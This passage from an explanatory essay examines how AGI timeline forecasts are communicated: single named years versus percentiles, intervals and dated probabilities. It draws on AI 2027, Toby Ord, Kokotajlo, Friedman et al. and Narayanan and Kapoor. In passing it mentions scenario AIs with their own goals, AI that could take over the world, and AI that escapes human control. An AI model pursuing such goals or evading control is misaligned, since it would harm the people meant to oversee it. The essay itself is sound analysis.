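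Reporters don't always present a named year as a firm prediction. On 19 November 2026 the news site Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), whose headline continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The headline leaves out the later dates, but "may" and "as soon as" present 2027 as an early possibility, so it will still have been accurate if superintelligent AI doesn't arrive that year. No experiment seems to have tested how wide a range of dates people imagine when they hear a single year given for AI.

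A single year can't convey both how soon AGI might come and how late. If people do treat the year as a deadline, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who names her median will disappoint them half the time, because AGI will arrive later. She could name her 90th percentile instead and disappoint people only one time in ten, but that year can be too distant to convey urgency. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was after 2050.

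Ord expects some backlash in 2027 because so many people heard of the scenario and so many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. But if AI takes over AI research during 2027, those who dismissed the date may lose credibility instead. Ord also fears harm to lesser-known people who merely agreed with a failed forecast, and Hinton's and Musk's missed dates are a poor guide to that risk.

### What a concrete date is good for

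*AI 2027* complains in its introduction that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". It invites people to dispute its scenario and announces plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland told AXRP that a forecaster who avoids details is more likely to be right but gives other people less to build on or object to. For instance, he thought the AIs' specific goals in the story were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The scenario includes them anyway because a critic can argue with a specific goal.

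Working through a story in detail can also reveal problems that a probability distribution can't. The authors tried to write a happy ending in which humanity had more than a few months to get AI under control, but gave up because they couldn't find a realistic way for governments to cooperate for that long.

This is a good argument for writing dated stories but a weaker one for offering a year as a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario because it contained test scores and revenues for particular months. A forecaster can attach ranges to figures like those and still have them graded. She can also publish a story alongside a distribution, as the AI Futures Project did, and put the distribution where people will see it.

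### Planning for early arrival

A year can also deserve attention out of proportion to its probability. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of transforming the world within five years and an 80% chance of doing so later, and that preparation does four times as much good if the transformation comes early. The two cases then deserve equal effort (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If preparation does more than four times as much good, the early case deserves most of the effort even though it probably won't happen.

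One commenter on Ord's essay gave three reasons to expect a large multiplier: few people are preparing now, it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's, and early arrival would probably be more dangerous. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at only about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

Ord agrees that governments should prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would suggest. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take longer, such as a book, which takes about five years from plan to impact. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is worth writing if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project with immediate results. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast of roughly even odds of AGI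 within five years, the book would have to do about twice as much good as the immediate project.

Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano that might erupt within one year or after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes late enough to build them. A mayor who picked one date would probably neglect one of the two.

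The leverage argument is a reason to prepare for AI arriving in 2027, but a bad reason to tell people it will, because listeners who don't know that a forecaster has already adjusted for importance may adjust again. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and an importance multiplier of four, so that half the effort should go to the early case. If the forecaster announces a 50% chance to get people to split their effort evenly, a listener who applies the same multiplier will put 80% of her effort into the early case.

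In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, one participant objected that forecasts of early dates spread because they are surprising, not because anyone has calculated their leverage, so they will get the attention they deserve only by luck. The participant suggested correcting for this advantage first, then deciding how much extra weight to give early dates. This seems right, although nobody has measured how large the correction should be.

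The remaining argument for naming a year is that people ignore vague warnings. One of Ord's readers had been telling friends that AI catastrophe "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and felt that most people found this uselessly vague. They may have, but "could well be" doesn't give a probability. In the experiments on advice, people rarely minded a range when the adviser said how likely it was.

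### How much information a probability can carry

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story and then tests whether forecasters lose anything by being vague.

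They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament on world politics. They sorted the forecasts into a few categories and replaced each one with the midpoint of its category. With three equal categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores, which measure error, before and after. On average, the error grew by this much:

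| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we believe" | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal ones | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies defined them in 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Rounding increased the superforecasters' errors by such large percentages partly because those errors were tiny to begin with. Someone who gives a 98% chance to an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004, and rounding her forecast to 83.3% makes the score about 70 times worse. Still, rounding did make the forecasts less accurate, and superforecasters could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability on average. That is a good reason to write "30%" instead of "a fair chance", but it doesn't justify decimal places.

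When Friedman and colleagues rounded the whole group's forecasts near 0% or 100% to less extreme values, those forecasts did slightly better on the log score, which suggests that many forecasters were overconfident.

The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that their data can't show what happens over several years. The result therefore supports detailed probabilities for next quarter's AI benchmarks much better than for AGI in 2035. It also concerns precise probabilities, which are different from precise dates. "A 28% chance by January 2029" is a precise probability that leaves the date very uncertain, while "AGI in 2029" omits the probability, much as the military chiefs did.

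The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some AI probabilities do more harm than good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify a figure for the chance of AI causing human extinction, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. Forecasters therefore rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

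Track records can't settle a disagreement about small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart by log score would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will treat guesses as measurements and adopt costly policies because of them.

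They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that, by the same reasoning, the policies should also help if the risk is high. That seems fair, and deciding how much to spend on each possibility requires at least a rough probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI milestones, because a forecaster can build a track record on them. They object to how the milestones are defined. Metaculus users gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 96% chance before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure. But the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so they thought the answer mattered little for policy.

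Ord's milestone matters a great deal for policy but is very hard to check. One reader warned him that people might argue for years about whether an AI could take over the world. Ord answered that if he used a checkable milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote workers, he would still have to estimate how it relates to the dangers he cares about, and its date might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans. His objection is reasonable, but keeping his original milestone means that nobody may ever be able to score his forecast.

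### Four ways to publish one forecast

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI as good as top experts at nearly everything can be written in all of these ways:

| Form | The forecast | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Median with 80% interval | 2030, with an 80% chance of 2027 to some time after 2050 | How the probability is spread inside the interval, including the peak in 2028 |
| Three percentiles | A 25% chance by late 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by the end of 2036 | How late the last quarter runs |
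| Probability by a fixed date | A 28% chance by January 2029 | Whether the other 72% falls mostly in the 2030s or the 2090s |
| A sentence | Possible before 2030, probable before 2040 | All the probabilities |

A sentence that gives the odds in words is the easiest kind of forecast to remember and the least informative. People have taken "a possibility" to mean anything from 0.1% to 45%, and "probable" to mean anything from 55% to 90%. The same sentence could describe both Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's, although Ord gave his milestone a 10–20% chance of arriving before 2030 and Kokotajlo gave his between 27% and 50%. Ord suggested a similar sentence to a reader whose friends wanted something less vague. It would be adequate for conversation but too imprecise for a ministry to use in planning.

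One of Ord's commenters favoured giving three percentiles. American universities already publish the middle range of their students' test scores, and families seem to understand it. Another commenter doubted that one in ten of the people he knew would understand three numbers. Readers also have to work backwards from percentiles to find the chance of AGI before a particular election or the end of their degree.

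A probability by a fixed date answers that kind of question directly, and anyone can score it once the date arrives, provided the milestone is clear. But one date shows little of the distribution. Two dates are much better, as Adamczewski recommended for surveys. "A 28% chance by January 2029 and 63% by January 2033" is short enough for a newspaper's opening paragraph. It shows that arrival during the current presidential term is a serious possibility, and that arrival could well come after the next term. It still leaves out the more than one-in-ten chance that Kokotajlo gave to arrival after 2050, so anyone planning several decades ahead would need a third date.
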